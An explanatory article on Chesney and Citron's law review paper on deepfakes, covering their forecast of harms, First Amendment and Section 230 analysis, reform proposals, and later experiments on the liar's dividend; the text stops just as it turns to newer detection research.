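# Chesney and Citron on Deepfakes: Their Legal Proposals and the Liar's Dividend

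## What did Chesney and Citron think deepfakes would do?

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The name comes from pornography that users of the forum site Reddit were making by early 2018, in which they put the faces of female celebrities into sex videos. One subreddit devoted to this, since closed, drew more than 100,000 users. Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, expected the technique to do damage far outside pornography. Chesney, of the University of Texas, had co-founded the national security site Lawfare. Citron, a privacy scholar, was vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online abuse. They posted a draft of their article *Deep Fakes* in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published the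 finished version in December 2019.

Chesney and Citron claimed to offer the first comprehensive survey of the harms and of the possible responses, though they did not claim to be the first to foresee harm. They also wanted to warn early about one response, commercial services that would record a customer's whole life as an alibi against fakes. They used the term "deep fake" loosely, for any highly realistic picture, video or sound recording that someone has falsified digitally. This usage is broader than the definition above because it requires neither machine learning nor a real person as the subject, though nearly all their examples have both.

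### Why the tools would spread

Their account of the technology, now dated, centres on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces imitations of real examples and another measures how closely they match. Feedback from the second network improves the next round of fakes. Researchers at the University of Washington had already used a neural network to alter video of Barack Obama so that he appeared to say things he hadn't. Amateurs could use a desktop program called Fake App. A *New York Times* reporter who tried it needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, and the result was only semi-realistic. After he found someone experienced to help, he got a convincing video of himself as the television host Jimmy Kimmel.

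*Deep Fakes* bases its forecast that such tools would reach everyone on an argument about scarcity from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*. Dangerous technologies tend to spread unless they need a scarce input that a government can guard. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are tangible and hard to get, while deepfakes need knowledge, which is harder to control. Its holders must want to keep it secret and must guard against theft and careless disclosure, but academics and companies often have good reasons to publish or sell it. Chesney and Citron therefore expected easy-to-use tools to arrive by both legal and illegal routes, as photo-editing software and malware services had. Their reasoning does not depend on GANs or any one program.

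### Why the fakes would travel

A fake is of little use without an audience. A generation earlier, a handful of broadcasters and publishers decided what most people saw, but social media had removed much of that gatekeeping. Chesney and Citron thought three habits of people online would then help fakes spread.

One is the information cascade. People cannot check everything, so they rely on what they assume others have checked, and pass it on. Each person who shares a claim makes it look more credible to the next, and eventually news organisations notice the surge and cover it. Cascades spread true information as well as false, including genuine footage of police torture during the Arab Spring.

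People are also drawn to news that is negative and new. For this point, Chesney and Citron relied on a study of 126,000 news stories shared on Twitter. After controlling for differences between the accounts that started the stories, the researchers found that falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than accurate news. Bots spread true and false stories at the same rate, so the gap came from human users. Replies to false stories tended to express surprise and disgust, and the researchers guessed that people shared these stories more because they seemed more novel.

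*Deep Fakes* also describes filter bubbles, in which users share what they already agree with, ranking algorithms favour what their friends have shared, and corrections fail to reach them. It cites a study of Facebook users in which people who had read a fake story almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it.

The Twitter study is the strongest evidence here, but it measured how false news in general spreads. Chesney and Citron reasonably inferred that fake video and audio would spread at least as well.

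Chesney and Citron's opening example shows these forces at work on a much cruder fake. Emma González survived the February 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, and became a prominent campaigner for gun control. A *Teen Vogue* video showed González tearing up a sheet with a bullseye target on it. Someone altered a still from the video to show González tearing up the US Constitution instead, and passed it off as real. The picture went viral. A more obviously fake version of the video followed, and the actor Adam Baldwin shared it with his quarter of a million Twitter followers.

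Chesney and Citron gave three reasons why the fakes did limited harm. The genuine image was already widely circulated, so people could quickly compare it with the fakes. Journalists were following the gun control debate and spent time debunking them. The fakes were also poorly made, though many people still believed them. A good deepfake of a private person might have no famous original to compare it with, no reporters covering the story and no visible flaws.

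### The harms, and some benefits

Chesney and Citron first consider harms to individuals and organisations, which they divide into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation means taking something from the victim. A blackmailer can demand money, business secrets or real nude pictures in return for suppressing a fake, and the victim may comply, justifiably fearing that no denial will catch up with the fake. A fraudster can back a false kidnapping claim with a fake recording of the supposed hostage. Exploitation also includes intimate deepfakes, which are sexual fakes of a real person made or shared without consent. One user of the chat service Discord had made what he called a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Chesney and Citron expected most victims to be female, as with cyberstalking and the sharing of real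 intimate images. They expected some makers to want only to terrify their victims, not to gain money or gratification.

Sabotage means damaging a rival's chances in love, work, sport or business. Chesney and Citron's best example is a sports draft. A compromising video of a top prospect appears just as the draft begins, cautious teams choose other players, and the prospect has lost millions of dollars by the time anyone exposes the fake. They called such a moment a "decisional chokepoint", a short window in which people make a choice they cannot take back. A company bidding for a contract or negotiating a merger faces the same danger.

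From there *Deep Fakes* moves to society at large.

| Harm to society | What Chesney and Citron had in mind |
|---|---|
| Democratic debate | Manufactured "facts" keep people arguing over what is real, so that they never get to policy |
| Elections | A damaging fake comes out too late for the candidate to answer it |
| Trust in institutions | A video shows FBI agents plotting to abuse their powers, or immigration officers mistreating a child |
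| Social divisions | A police officer appears to shoot an unarmed person, or a community leader to call for attacks on the police |
| Public safety | A faked phone call from the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lends weight to an epidemic hoax |
| Diplomacy | A fake released during a summit inflames the public and ties a government's hands |
| National security | American soldiers appear to kill civilians, and someone attacks troops in revenge |
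| Journalism | Editors hold back real footage for fear that it is fake, or fall for a sting |

Chesney and Citron also described a different kind of harm, the liar's dividend. This is the benefit a liar gains from people knowing that deepfakes exist, which makes it easier to dismiss true evidence as fake.

Most of the harms Chesney and Citron described were predictions. The malicious deepfakes they could cite were sexual ones. Their political cases were either hypothetical or older deceptions that a deepfake might have made worse. In the 2017 French presidential election, for instance, Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them in bulk. The operation failed, partly because the hackers left traces, Macron's team had planted false documents of its own, and the release left enough time to expose the alterations. Chesney and Citron argued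 that a convincing fake recording of Macron, released as the polls opened, would have left no time to expose it. They thought a well-timed fake was bound to tip an election "sooner or later."

Chesney and Citron also saw good uses for deepfakes in education, art and what they called autonomy. A teacher could have historical figures address a class, or redub a scene from a war film so that a commander and her legal adviser discuss the laws of war, with new dialogue for each hypothetical case. Film-makers had already recreated the late Peter Cushing on screen for *Rogue One*, and satirists could put words into politicians' mouths. Synthetic speech could give people paralysed by ALS, a degenerative nerve disease, their own voices back. These uses matter to the legal argument because any law broad enough to cover every harmful fake might cover them too.

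### False speech and the First Amendment

Any American law against deepfakes has to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech and protects false speech more than many people expect.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an elected official in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a newspaper advertisement about police action against civil rights demonstrators. Some of the advertisement's statements were untrue, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that factual error was not enough for an award of damages. The official had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court worried that people who risked ruin for every mistake would also keep quiet about true things. Someone who makes a deepfake to deceive knows that it is false, so the rule mainly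 protects people who share it in good faith.

*Sullivan* left open whether the government may punish a lie simply for being a lie. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that question in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005. Six justices voted to strike down the law, but they did not agree on why.

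Justice Kennedy wrote for four justices. In their view, the government may restrict speech because of its content only within a few historic categories, including defamation, fraud, true threats, incitement and speech integral to a crime. Falsehood alone is not one of them. Outside those categories, a restriction must be "actually necessary" to a compelling interest and the least restrictive means available. The Stolen Valor Act failed this test. It covered whispered conversations at home as well as public speeches, and it applied whether or not the liar hoped to gain anything. An online database of medal winners would have exposed impostors without prosecuting anyone, and the public had in fact ridiculed Alvarez.

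Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that asks whether a law harms speech out of proportion to its benefits. They also found the Act too broad, but they would have been open to a narrower statute, such as one that required proof of specific harm or covered only settings where such lies were likely to hurt someone.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, would have upheld the Act. They thought that false statements of fact deserve no protection in their own right when they do real harm and serve no legitimate interest. Even they made an exception for subjects such as history, religion and the social sciences, where a state that punishes false statements is likely to suppress true ones as well.

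Chesney and Citron oversimplified the three opinions a little when they took from them a consensus that laws against false statements on matters of public concern must pass strict scrutiny. Under that test, the most demanding in constitutional law, a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected*, counts five justices who agreed that lies on such subjects are generally protected, and in a blog post at Reason he adds "in many contexts." In the relevant passage, Alito wrote of a "grave and unacceptable danger" to truthful speech but named no test.

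*Alvarez* is also hard to apply to deepfakes. Kennedy trusted true speech to defeat false speech and quoted Justice Brandeis in support. But Brandeis prescribed that remedy only when there is time for discussion, and there is no time when a fake appears on the eve of an election.

### Section 230

The other rule, Section 230, concerns the companies that carry the fakes. Congress passed it in 1996, after a trial court had held the online service Prodigy liable as the publisher of defamatory comments on its bulletin boards because it had tried and failed to filter the boards for profanity. A service that did no screening might have been safer. Representative Chris Cox, who read about the case, and Representative Ron Wyden wanted to keep companies from being held liable because they screened content.

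The provision, which the U.S. Code titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, does this in two parts. Subsection (c)(1) bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from civil liability when it acts in good faith to remove or restrict material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable. These protections don't apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

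Only the protection for removing material depends on good faith. The text of (c)(1) has no such condition, and courts had interpreted it as granting very broad immunity. According to *Deep Fakes*, by 2019 this immunity had covered services that republished material they knew was illegal, that solicited illegal material while ensuring that those responsible could not be identified, and that altered their sites in ways that helped criminals avoid capture. Chesney and Citron accepted that the early internet might not have grown without the immunity, but they objected that the threat of liability no longer gave platforms any reason to remove illegal material, and that victims had no legal way to make them remove it.

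Their example was Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend set up profiles in Herrick's name on the dating app Grindr and sent other users to his home and workplace. Chesney and Citron wrote that more than 1,000 men came to his home demanding sex, while a legal blog post, Art Leonard Observations' *Herrick Loses 2nd Circuit Appeal in Grindr Cyberharassment Case*, reports that more than a thousand people contacted him at home and at work. Herrick complained to Grindr many times without result, and then sued.

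Herrick's lawyers tried to get around Section 230 by arguing that the case was about a defective product, an app without the safety features that would have stopped impersonation, and not about publishing. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). It found that Grindr was an interactive computer service, that the claims rested on information from someone else, and that they treated Grindr as the publisher of that information. The court reasoned that safety features mattered to Herrick's injury only because they would have made the false profiles harder to post or easier to remove, and deciding what to post or remove is what publishers do. Herrick also could not sue over the functions that matched users and showed their location, since these were neutral tools, equally available to honest users and bad ones. His claims that Grindr had misled him failed on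 other grounds, partly because its terms of service disclaimed any duty to monitor what users posted.

The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later courts, but the judges could cite a majority of the federal appeals circuits that read the statute just as broadly. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case, *Herrick v. Grindr LLC*, in October 2019. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, if an anonymous user impersonated someone in a deepfake, the victim would usually have had no claim against the platform that carried it, even if the platform had ignored every complaint.

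## What did they propose, and why not a ban?

Chesney and Citron found no single remedy for deepfakes, and they firmly recommended only a few of the many responses they surveyed. They proposed that Congress make a platform's Section 230 immunity depend on its conduct, that the president declare a national emergency that would permit sanctions on foreign disinformation, and that platforms adopt clear rules on deepfakes and let users contest removals. They advised against a general ban and urged caution about services that record people's lives. For most other tools, from lawsuits under existing law to covert action, they explained the uses and limits of each.

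### Detection

If software could reliably detect deepfakes, legal remedies would be less necessary. *Deep Fakes* describes two early attempts at such software by the image-hosting company Gfycat. One program looked for frames in which the face had flaws, so it fails on better fakes. The other masked the face and searched the internet for the same body and background, so it fails when the original footage has never been online.

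Chesney and Citron expected the makers of fakes to stay ahead of detection, partly because someone who knows how a detector works can train a GAN to get past it. David Gunning, who ran a detection project at the US military research agency DARPA, said that a GAN given every known detection technique could in theory pass them all. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, thought a conclusive test for fakes was decades away.

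Farid's later experience supports this pessimism. According to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he now finds that deepfakes evade tools he built to catch them. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports his estimate that half of widely viewed internet content is fake.

Even a perfect detector on the large platforms would not catch a fake emailed to a victim's employer, and some viewers would still believe a fake that suited them.

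### The case against a ban

Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban partly because altering a recording is not harmful in itself. A ban would cover routine edits that make a picture clearer, and would discourage experiments in history, science, art and education. They also had doubts about a narrower law that would apply only if the maker intended to deceive and the fake caused serious harm. Officials would have to decide what was true and what the speaker had meant, often in the middle of a political fight. The legal scholar James Weinstein, whom they cite, warned that officials are more likely to see a falsehood as a deliberate lie, rather than an honest mistake, when they dislike the speaker's views. A president or governor could use even the narrower law against people who made parodies.

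This objection is weaker than it seems, because courts hearing a politician's libel suit already decide whether the speaker knew the statement was false. But a general ban would cover every subject and let prosecutors choose whom to prosecute. That danger is serious for political fakes but much smaller for intimate deepfakes, where a court can recognise the harm without settling a public controversy.

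Their other argument was that courts would probably find a flat ban unconstitutional, because under *Alvarez* the government cannot punish speech merely because it is false. Narrower laws could survive if they covered only speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as fakes used for blackmail. Chesney and Citron also thought that legislators could forbid the impersonation of public officials. They followed the legal scholar Helen Norton, who argues that lies about who is speaking deprive listeners of a way to judge what they hear.

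### What one victim could do

Suppose someone copies photographs from a private woman's Instagram account, makes an intimate deepfake and posts it anonymously. To sue the maker, she must first identify him. The file's metadata may not help, and a careful poster can use Tor, software that conceals a user's internet address. If she does identify him, he may live abroad, where an American court can't practically reach him, or have no money to pay damages. She has to pay for the lawsuit even if she recovers nothing. Unless the court lets her use a pseudonym, the suit may also draw more attention to the video.

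If she can get past all this, she can bring several claims under existing law. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had listed much the same ones in a February 2018 post, *We Don't Need New Laws for Faked Videos, We Already Have Them*.

The best claims for a woman shown in a fake sex video are defamation, false light and intentional infliction of emotional distress. States may let a private person win a defamation claim by proving that the defendant was negligent about the truth, but a public figure must prove actual malice. False light covers a misleading impression that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and Greene notes that about two-thirds of states recognise it. An emotional distress claim requires "extreme and outrageous" conduct, and Chesney and Citron thought that circulating a fake sex video would usually qualify. This claim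 may matter most when the maker labels the video as fake, because viewers are then not deceived, which weakens the other two claims, but the woman is still humiliated.

A copyright claim is less certain. She owns the copyright in a photograph only if she took it. If she did, she can send the platform a takedown notice, and Section 230 doesn't protect the platform from copyright claims. But the maker may argue that the deepfake is a fair use of the photograph, and in 2019 courts had no track record on that question.

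The right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their likeness, helps even less, since a vengeful former partner usually makes no money from the video. Other privacy claims also fit badly, because the video discloses no private fact if the source photographs were public, and its maker did not intrude on any private space.

Criminal law avoids some of these problems. Someone with no money to pay damages can still go to prison, and investigators can trace people whom a private plaintiff cannot. The federal cyberstalking statute covers online conduct meant to intimidate a person and reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Several states also make it a crime to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud them.

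Getting anyone to enforce these laws is difficult. Local police often lack the training to investigate online abuse. Federal prosecutors had a better record but too little capacity, so Chesney and Citron expected them to pursue only the most extreme cases.

Greene concluded from his list that existing law should be enough. Extortion laws cover demanding money to suppress a deepfake, and harassment laws cover using one to harass someone. He argued that any law aimed at the technology itself would threaten parody and other legitimate uses. Chesney and Citron agreed with much of this, including the objection to a ban. But Greene's argument mainly shows that the maker has done something unlawful. It does not help a victim who cannot identify the maker, so Chesney and Citron turned to the platforms.

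### The reasonable-steps condition

A platform is easy to identify and can take a video down, but Section 230 protects it from the woman's claims for defamation, false light and emotional distress. Chesney and Citron proposed that a platform should get this protection, in subsection (c)(1), only if it could show that it had taken "reasonable steps" to ensure that people were not using it for illegal ends. Citron had published a similar proposal with Benjamin Wittes in 2017.

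A platform that met this condition would keep its immunity. Without immunity, it would owe the woman damages only if she proved her claim against it as a publisher.

What counts as reasonable would vary with the platform and change with the technology. Chesney and Citron accepted that a network with millions of posts a day could not answer every complaint within a day or two, but it might still use software to block copies of material already found unlawful. Facebook was doing something similar with intimate images that broke its rules. It kept a digital fingerprint of each one and checked new uploads against it. Because deepfake detectors were weak in 2019, the condition could not have required platforms to recognise every new deepfake. In the woman's case, it would mostly have meant responding to her complaint and preventing the video from being posted again.

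Chesney and Citron knew that the threat of liability might make platforms remove too much, or close altogether, so they suggested four safeguards:

- **A sunset clause with data gathering.** The amendment would expire unless Congress renewed it. Congress would first collect figures on what platforms removed, how often, and how far they relied on automatic filters.
- **Caps on damages.** These would reduce the fear of enormous jury awards.
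- **Protection against suits meant to silence speech.** A federal "anti-SLAPP" rule would deter frivolous cases brought to suppress lawful expression.
- **Notice before suit.** A victim would first have to tell the platform about the material and give it a fixed time to respond.

The safeguards reduce the risk of over-removal but do not eliminate it. A platform that leaves up a disputed video might have to defend its practices in court, while subsection (c)(2) would still protect it if it removed the video in good faith. Removal is therefore the safer choice, even when the complaint is doubtful. Notice before suit gives a platform time to investigate, but it also gives anyone who dislikes a post a way to pressure the platform.

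Critics also attacked the premise and the legal standard. An article on the legal news site Above the Law, replying to a magazine piece by Citron, called it a "completely false narrative" that websites have no incentive to moderate without legal pressure. But *Deep Fakes* acknowledges that morals, markets and politics already push platforms to screen content, and claims only that these pressures are usually too weak. The law professor Enrique Armijo saw a First Amendment problem, as the title of his article, *Reasonableness as Censorship*, indicates. A jury that decides whether a platform moderated reasonably is also judging, at least in part, which speech the platform should have removed.

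The historical record gives only mixed support to Chesney and Citron's argument that courts had extended Section 230 immunity well beyond what its drafters wanted, as Jeff Kosseff showed in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (2023). Kosseff, who also wrote a history of the law, had argued against changing it in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2019. The original bill did aim to encourage moderation, but House and Senate negotiators later changed its wording in important ways and left little explanation. In 2002 a House committee approved the courts' broad reading and wrote that the law was meant to protect against claims such as negligence. Cox and Wyden, who drafted the original bill, also defended a broad reading in a 2023 brief to the Supreme Court. The reasonable-steps condition would bring back an inquiry much like negligence, so reformers cannot easily present it as a return to the original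 plan. Congress is still free to change that plan, and the history does not settle whether it should.

### Citron's narrower version

In *How to Fix Section 230*, Citron (2023) later acknowledged that she and Wittes had not dealt with the uncertainty their proposal would create. Platforms can now have many cases dismissed at the start. Under a reasonableness test, the two sides would first have to exchange evidence about the platform's practices, and a jury would then decide whether those practices were reasonable. Without a list of duties, no platform could know in advance whether its practices would pass. Citron had learned from the 2018 sex-trafficking exception how platforms might react to such uncertainty.

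Her revised condition applies only to claims about intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyber harassment. Her definition of intimate privacy violations includes digital fabrication, so it covers intimate deepfakes. For these claims, Congress would define "reasonable steps" as six duties:

- give people a way to report abuse
- have a process for dealing with the reports
- try to stop the abuse from happening again
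- keep enough records for victims to identify their abusers and prove their cases
- remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone has posted without the subject's consent
- remove material that a court has found unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission or another expert agency could update the details. Citron would also deny immunity to sites that deliberately solicit, encourage or keep such abuse online. Section 230 already doesn't protect sites from federal criminal charges, but according to Citron no federal prosecutor had ever charged a website operator with aiding cyberstalking.

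For the woman with the anonymous tormentor, this proposal is better than the 2019 one. The record-keeping duty could help her find him, and the removal duty depends on her consent, so the platform does not have to decide whether the video is real. But other victims would lose protection. The revised condition would not cover a faked bribe just before an election or a fake video that ruins an athlete's draft prospects, because Citron defines harassment as a persistent course of conduct. The 2019 condition could have applied to such fakes if they were illegal, for example as defamation.

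Citron applied the new rules to Matthew Herrick's case against Grindr. According to his complaint, Grindr had received more than 100 emails about the false profiles and had refused to block the internet addresses behind them. Under her rules, a jury could have considered whether Grindr had done enough. She accepted that companies would have higher legal costs, might settle weak claims, and would sometimes remove lawful posts because someone complained. She thought the rules were still worthwhile because abuse also silences people. She answered the objection that small companies could not afford to comply by arguing that small sites can also do great damage.

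Kosseff still worried about unintended consequences, but he called her plan the most nuanced and narrowly focused of the reform proposals. That seems fair, because the narrower scope keeps most political speech out of the new rules, though the incentive to delete doubtful intimate material remains.

### Elections and foreign governments

The reasonable-steps condition applies to illegal uses of a platform, and lying to voters is often legal. Courts had struck down laws against election lies in Ohio and Minnesota. Chesney and Citron thought a ban on impersonating candidates might survive in court, but American prosecutors could do little to a foreign intelligence officer who never visits the United States.

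Chesney and Citron expected little from the three federal agencies they considered. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, so it could act against a deepfake that advertised a product. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, doubted that it could act against fake news, which tries to make people believe an idea rather than buy something. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasters and seemed to have no authority over what people post on social media. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) deals mainly with campaign money. It might require political advertisers to disclose that a video is fake, and the Supreme Court has upheld rules that make advertisers identify themselves. But the large online platforms were not then subject to those rules, and an effective deepfake would probably look like raw footage rather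 than an advertisement.

The United States has stronger tools against foreign governments and armed groups. During an armed conflict, its forces could break into an enemy's computer networks or capture the people who make the fakes. Striking those people would raise harder questions, since a civilian who only makes videos is not usually a lawful target. Covert action does not require an armed conflict. American agents might, for example, subtly alter a foreign GAN so that it works badly. But covert action will not deter a government that does not know who punished it or why. Chesney and Citron presented these as options and did not recommend using them in any particular case.

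Chesney and Citron recommended that the president declare a new national emergency directed at foreign attempts to inject false information into American politics, whether or not they involved hacking. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose sanctions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. President Obama had declared one in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, and he extended it to election interference after the 2016 vote. In March 2018 the Trump administration used it to sanction Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had spread false stories through fake American accounts. The Treasury also cited misappropriated information and stolen identities, so it was unclear whether disinformation alone would have been enough.

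This would clarify the legal basis for sanctions, but it is in tension with their case against a ban, since the executive branch would again be deciding which political claims are false. Limiting the sanctions to foreign actors reduces that risk.

### Platform rules

Chesney and Citron suspected that platforms' own rules might matter more than anything the government did. The First Amendment places few limits on what a private company removes, so platforms can forbid deepfakes that Congress cannot. Twitter already banned impersonation, and Google's policy on non-consensual pornography covered intimate deepfakes.

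Chesney and Citron wanted platforms to say exactly what they prohibit and to exempt satire, parody, art and education. They thought a platform that removes or hides a supposed deepfake should tell the user and offer a real chance to object. Otherwise, someone caught on a genuine recording could get it taken down by calling it fake. Automatic filters could flag material for human reviewers, but should not normally make the final decision unless the material is a copy of something people have already found fraudulent. Chesney and Citron proposed all this as voluntary good practice and did not ask Congress to require it.

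### Life logs and provenance

Chesney and Citron predicted that if neither technology nor law could stop deepfakes, people would start paying for alibis. A company would use wearable devices to record where a customer went, what surrounded them and perhaps what they said, and would store the record in a form that nobody could alter. They called this an immutable life log. When a fake appeared, the company would produce the record and ask its partner platforms to act quickly.

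Chesney and Citron expected the first customers to be politicians, celebrities and others whose careers depend on their reputations. Employers might then require some staff to wear the devices, both to protect and to monitor them, much as police departments had adopted body cameras.

Life logging would harm everyone else too. As more people recorded themselves, those who refused would begin to look as if they were hiding something, and they would still appear in other people's recordings. The companies would hold a very detailed record of human behaviour and be tempted to sell access to it. The police would also want access, though they would probably need a warrant, since the Supreme Court had required one for certain mobile phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Even with a warrant, investigators could come across unrelated offences and embarrassing secrets. Chesney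 and Citron did not rule out that life logs might do more good than harm under strict laws, but they urged society not to accept them without careful thought.

Provenance systems are a less intrusive form of authentication than life logs. They record where a particular piece of media came from and how it was changed, so users can choose which recordings to certify and do not have to record the rest of their day. One early example in *Deep Fakes* is ProofMode, an Android app that added detailed metadata to help people prove that their recordings of human rights abuses were real. However, metadata about time and place can still expose someone who needs to stay anonymous.

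This restraint also limits what provenance can prove. A provenance record can help show that a video is genuine, but a missing record does not show that a video is fake, since most genuine recordings may not have one. It also cannot give someone an alibi for a time when nobody was filming, which is the service a life log would offer. Chesney and Citron thought provenance systems would be of limited use until one became common enough for the major platforms to build it into their screening and require it for posting. It would also have to withstand users' attempts to get around it.

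## Does the liar's dividend exist?

Unlike most of the harms in *Deep Fakes*, which happen because people believe something false, the liar's dividend arises when people refuse to believe something true. Chesney and Citron described two ways deepfakes could help a guilty person escape blame. He could forge a recording that contradicts the accusation. They thought this was risky because an expert might expose the forgery, but less risky when no journalists are involved and nobody else has the skill to check. He could also simply claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake.

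Chesney and Citron expected this kind of denial to become easier as people learned what the technology could do. The dividend would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes." Distrust of the news would help the liar, and so would bias, because supporters who didn't want to believe a recording would have an excuse not to. Chesney and Citron feared that if people stopped trusting what they saw and heard, those whose opinions were most prominent would gain power, which suits authoritarian leaders.

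### How doubt weakens a real video

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A viewer thinks it 50 percent likely that a politician took a bribe. If he did, she puts the chance that a damaging video would appear at 0.4. Her conclusion then depends on how likely she thinks such a video would be if he were innocent. By Bayes' rule, her belief in his guilt after seeing the video is:

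(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × chance of the video if he is innocent)

If she thinks convincing fakes are very rare and puts that chance at 0.004, the video makes her 99 percent sure that he is guilty. If she has heard a lot about deepfakes and puts it at 0.1, the same video makes her only 80 percent sure.

If fakes really are that common, the viewer is right to trust the video less, and innocent people benefit from her caution. She makes a mistake only if she overestimates how common fakes are. Even then, a 25-fold increase in her estimate leaves her fairly sure of the politician's guilt. He gains more from viewers who were already on his side. With the same increase, someone who began by thinking guilt only 20 percent likely would end at 50 percent instead of 96.

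### Five experiments on false denials

The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the first experiments on whether such denials benefit the people who make them. Their article, *The Liar's Dividend*, appeared in the *American Political Science Review* online in 2024 and in print in 2025. They showed American adults a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Of the 15,287 participants, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched it on video. Some participants then saw a denial, which the researchers had written because the politicians had never made one.

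The denials came in two versions. One relied on the idea that people can no longer be sure what is true (informational uncertainty). The other blamed the politician's opponents, which gives supporters a reason to take his side (oppositional rallying). Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives changes in support in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

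| Study | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2021 | 2,503 | Against text, uncertainty raised support by 0.19 and rallying by 0.15. Neither worked against video |
| 2, April 2021 | 2,518 | Text only. A fact-check removed the gain from the uncertainty denial |
| 3, October 2021 | 2,996 | Text only. The uncertainty denial earned 0.10 more support than an apology |
| 4, November 2022 | 4,432 | Against text, uncertainty raised support by 0.24 and rallying by 0.21. Against video, only rallying worked, at 0.14 |
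| 5, November 2022 | 2,838 | Text only. Both denials reduced belief that the politician had made the remarks |

Schiff and colleagues combined the four studies that compared a denial with silence. For scandals reported in text, they estimated that support for the politician rose by 0.17 when the denial aimed to create uncertainty about the story and by 0.21 when it aimed to rally supporters. In Study 1, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial.

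These results are good evidence that lying can benefit the liar, but weaker evidence for the mechanism that Chesney and Citron described, in which the existence of deepfakes makes people doubt genuine recordings. The uncertainty denial comes closest to that mechanism, and it failed against video both times, although the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in Study 1 to 8 percent in Study 4. The denials worked best against written reports, which people could invent long before deepfakes existed.

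The denials didn't consistently make people disbelieve the scandal either. They had no significant effect on belief in Studies 1, 2 and 4. In Study 5 the researchers asked a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the denials lowered the share who believed it from 44 percent to about 35. Some of the earlier null results may therefore reflect poor measurement. But people may also reward a politician for fighting back, whatever they think happened.

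Study 3 supports the same conclusion. A plain denial that did not mention misinformation did almost as well as the uncertainty denial, and the difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that liars may gain no more today than in the past, though they could not rule out that plain denials have also become more effective.

Uncertainty and rallying both worked across party lines, although the researchers had expected uncertainty to work best on independents and rallying to work best on the politician's own party. Rallying raised support by 0.28 among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. The two labels therefore describe what the politician says better than they explain why people respond.

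Chesney and Citron had also worried about a wider loss of trust. A false denial did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but it left trust lower than an apology did, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

Fact-checking may reduce the liar's dividend, but the evidence is limited. In Study 2, the uncertainty denial raised support by only 0.08, which was barely significant, and a fact-check rejecting the denial brought that gain close to zero. Participants saw the correction immediately, whereas outside an experiment it may arrive days later or never reach the people who saw the denial.

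### A denial that worked against video

A small German experiment gives Chesney and Citron more support. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that participants in earlier research had trusted the videos partly because some were familiar. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of slurred speech by one of two American state politicians, and asked them to imagine a social media post alleging that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

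Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 for the two clips, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology. They were also more likely to think the video was fake. The average answer moved from undecided to leaning towards fake for one clip, and from leaning towards real to undecided for the other.

This is much closer to what Chesney and Citron predicted, but Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. A politician who apologizes admits to being drunk, so the gap may show how much apologizing hurts as well as how much denying helps. They also attribute only about a sixth of the gap to people thinking the video was fake. The rest had some other cause, perhaps that the politician had not confessed.

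### Can people tell what is real?

Both teams ran their experiments before video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 came out. Newer research on detection gives some idea of what has changed since.

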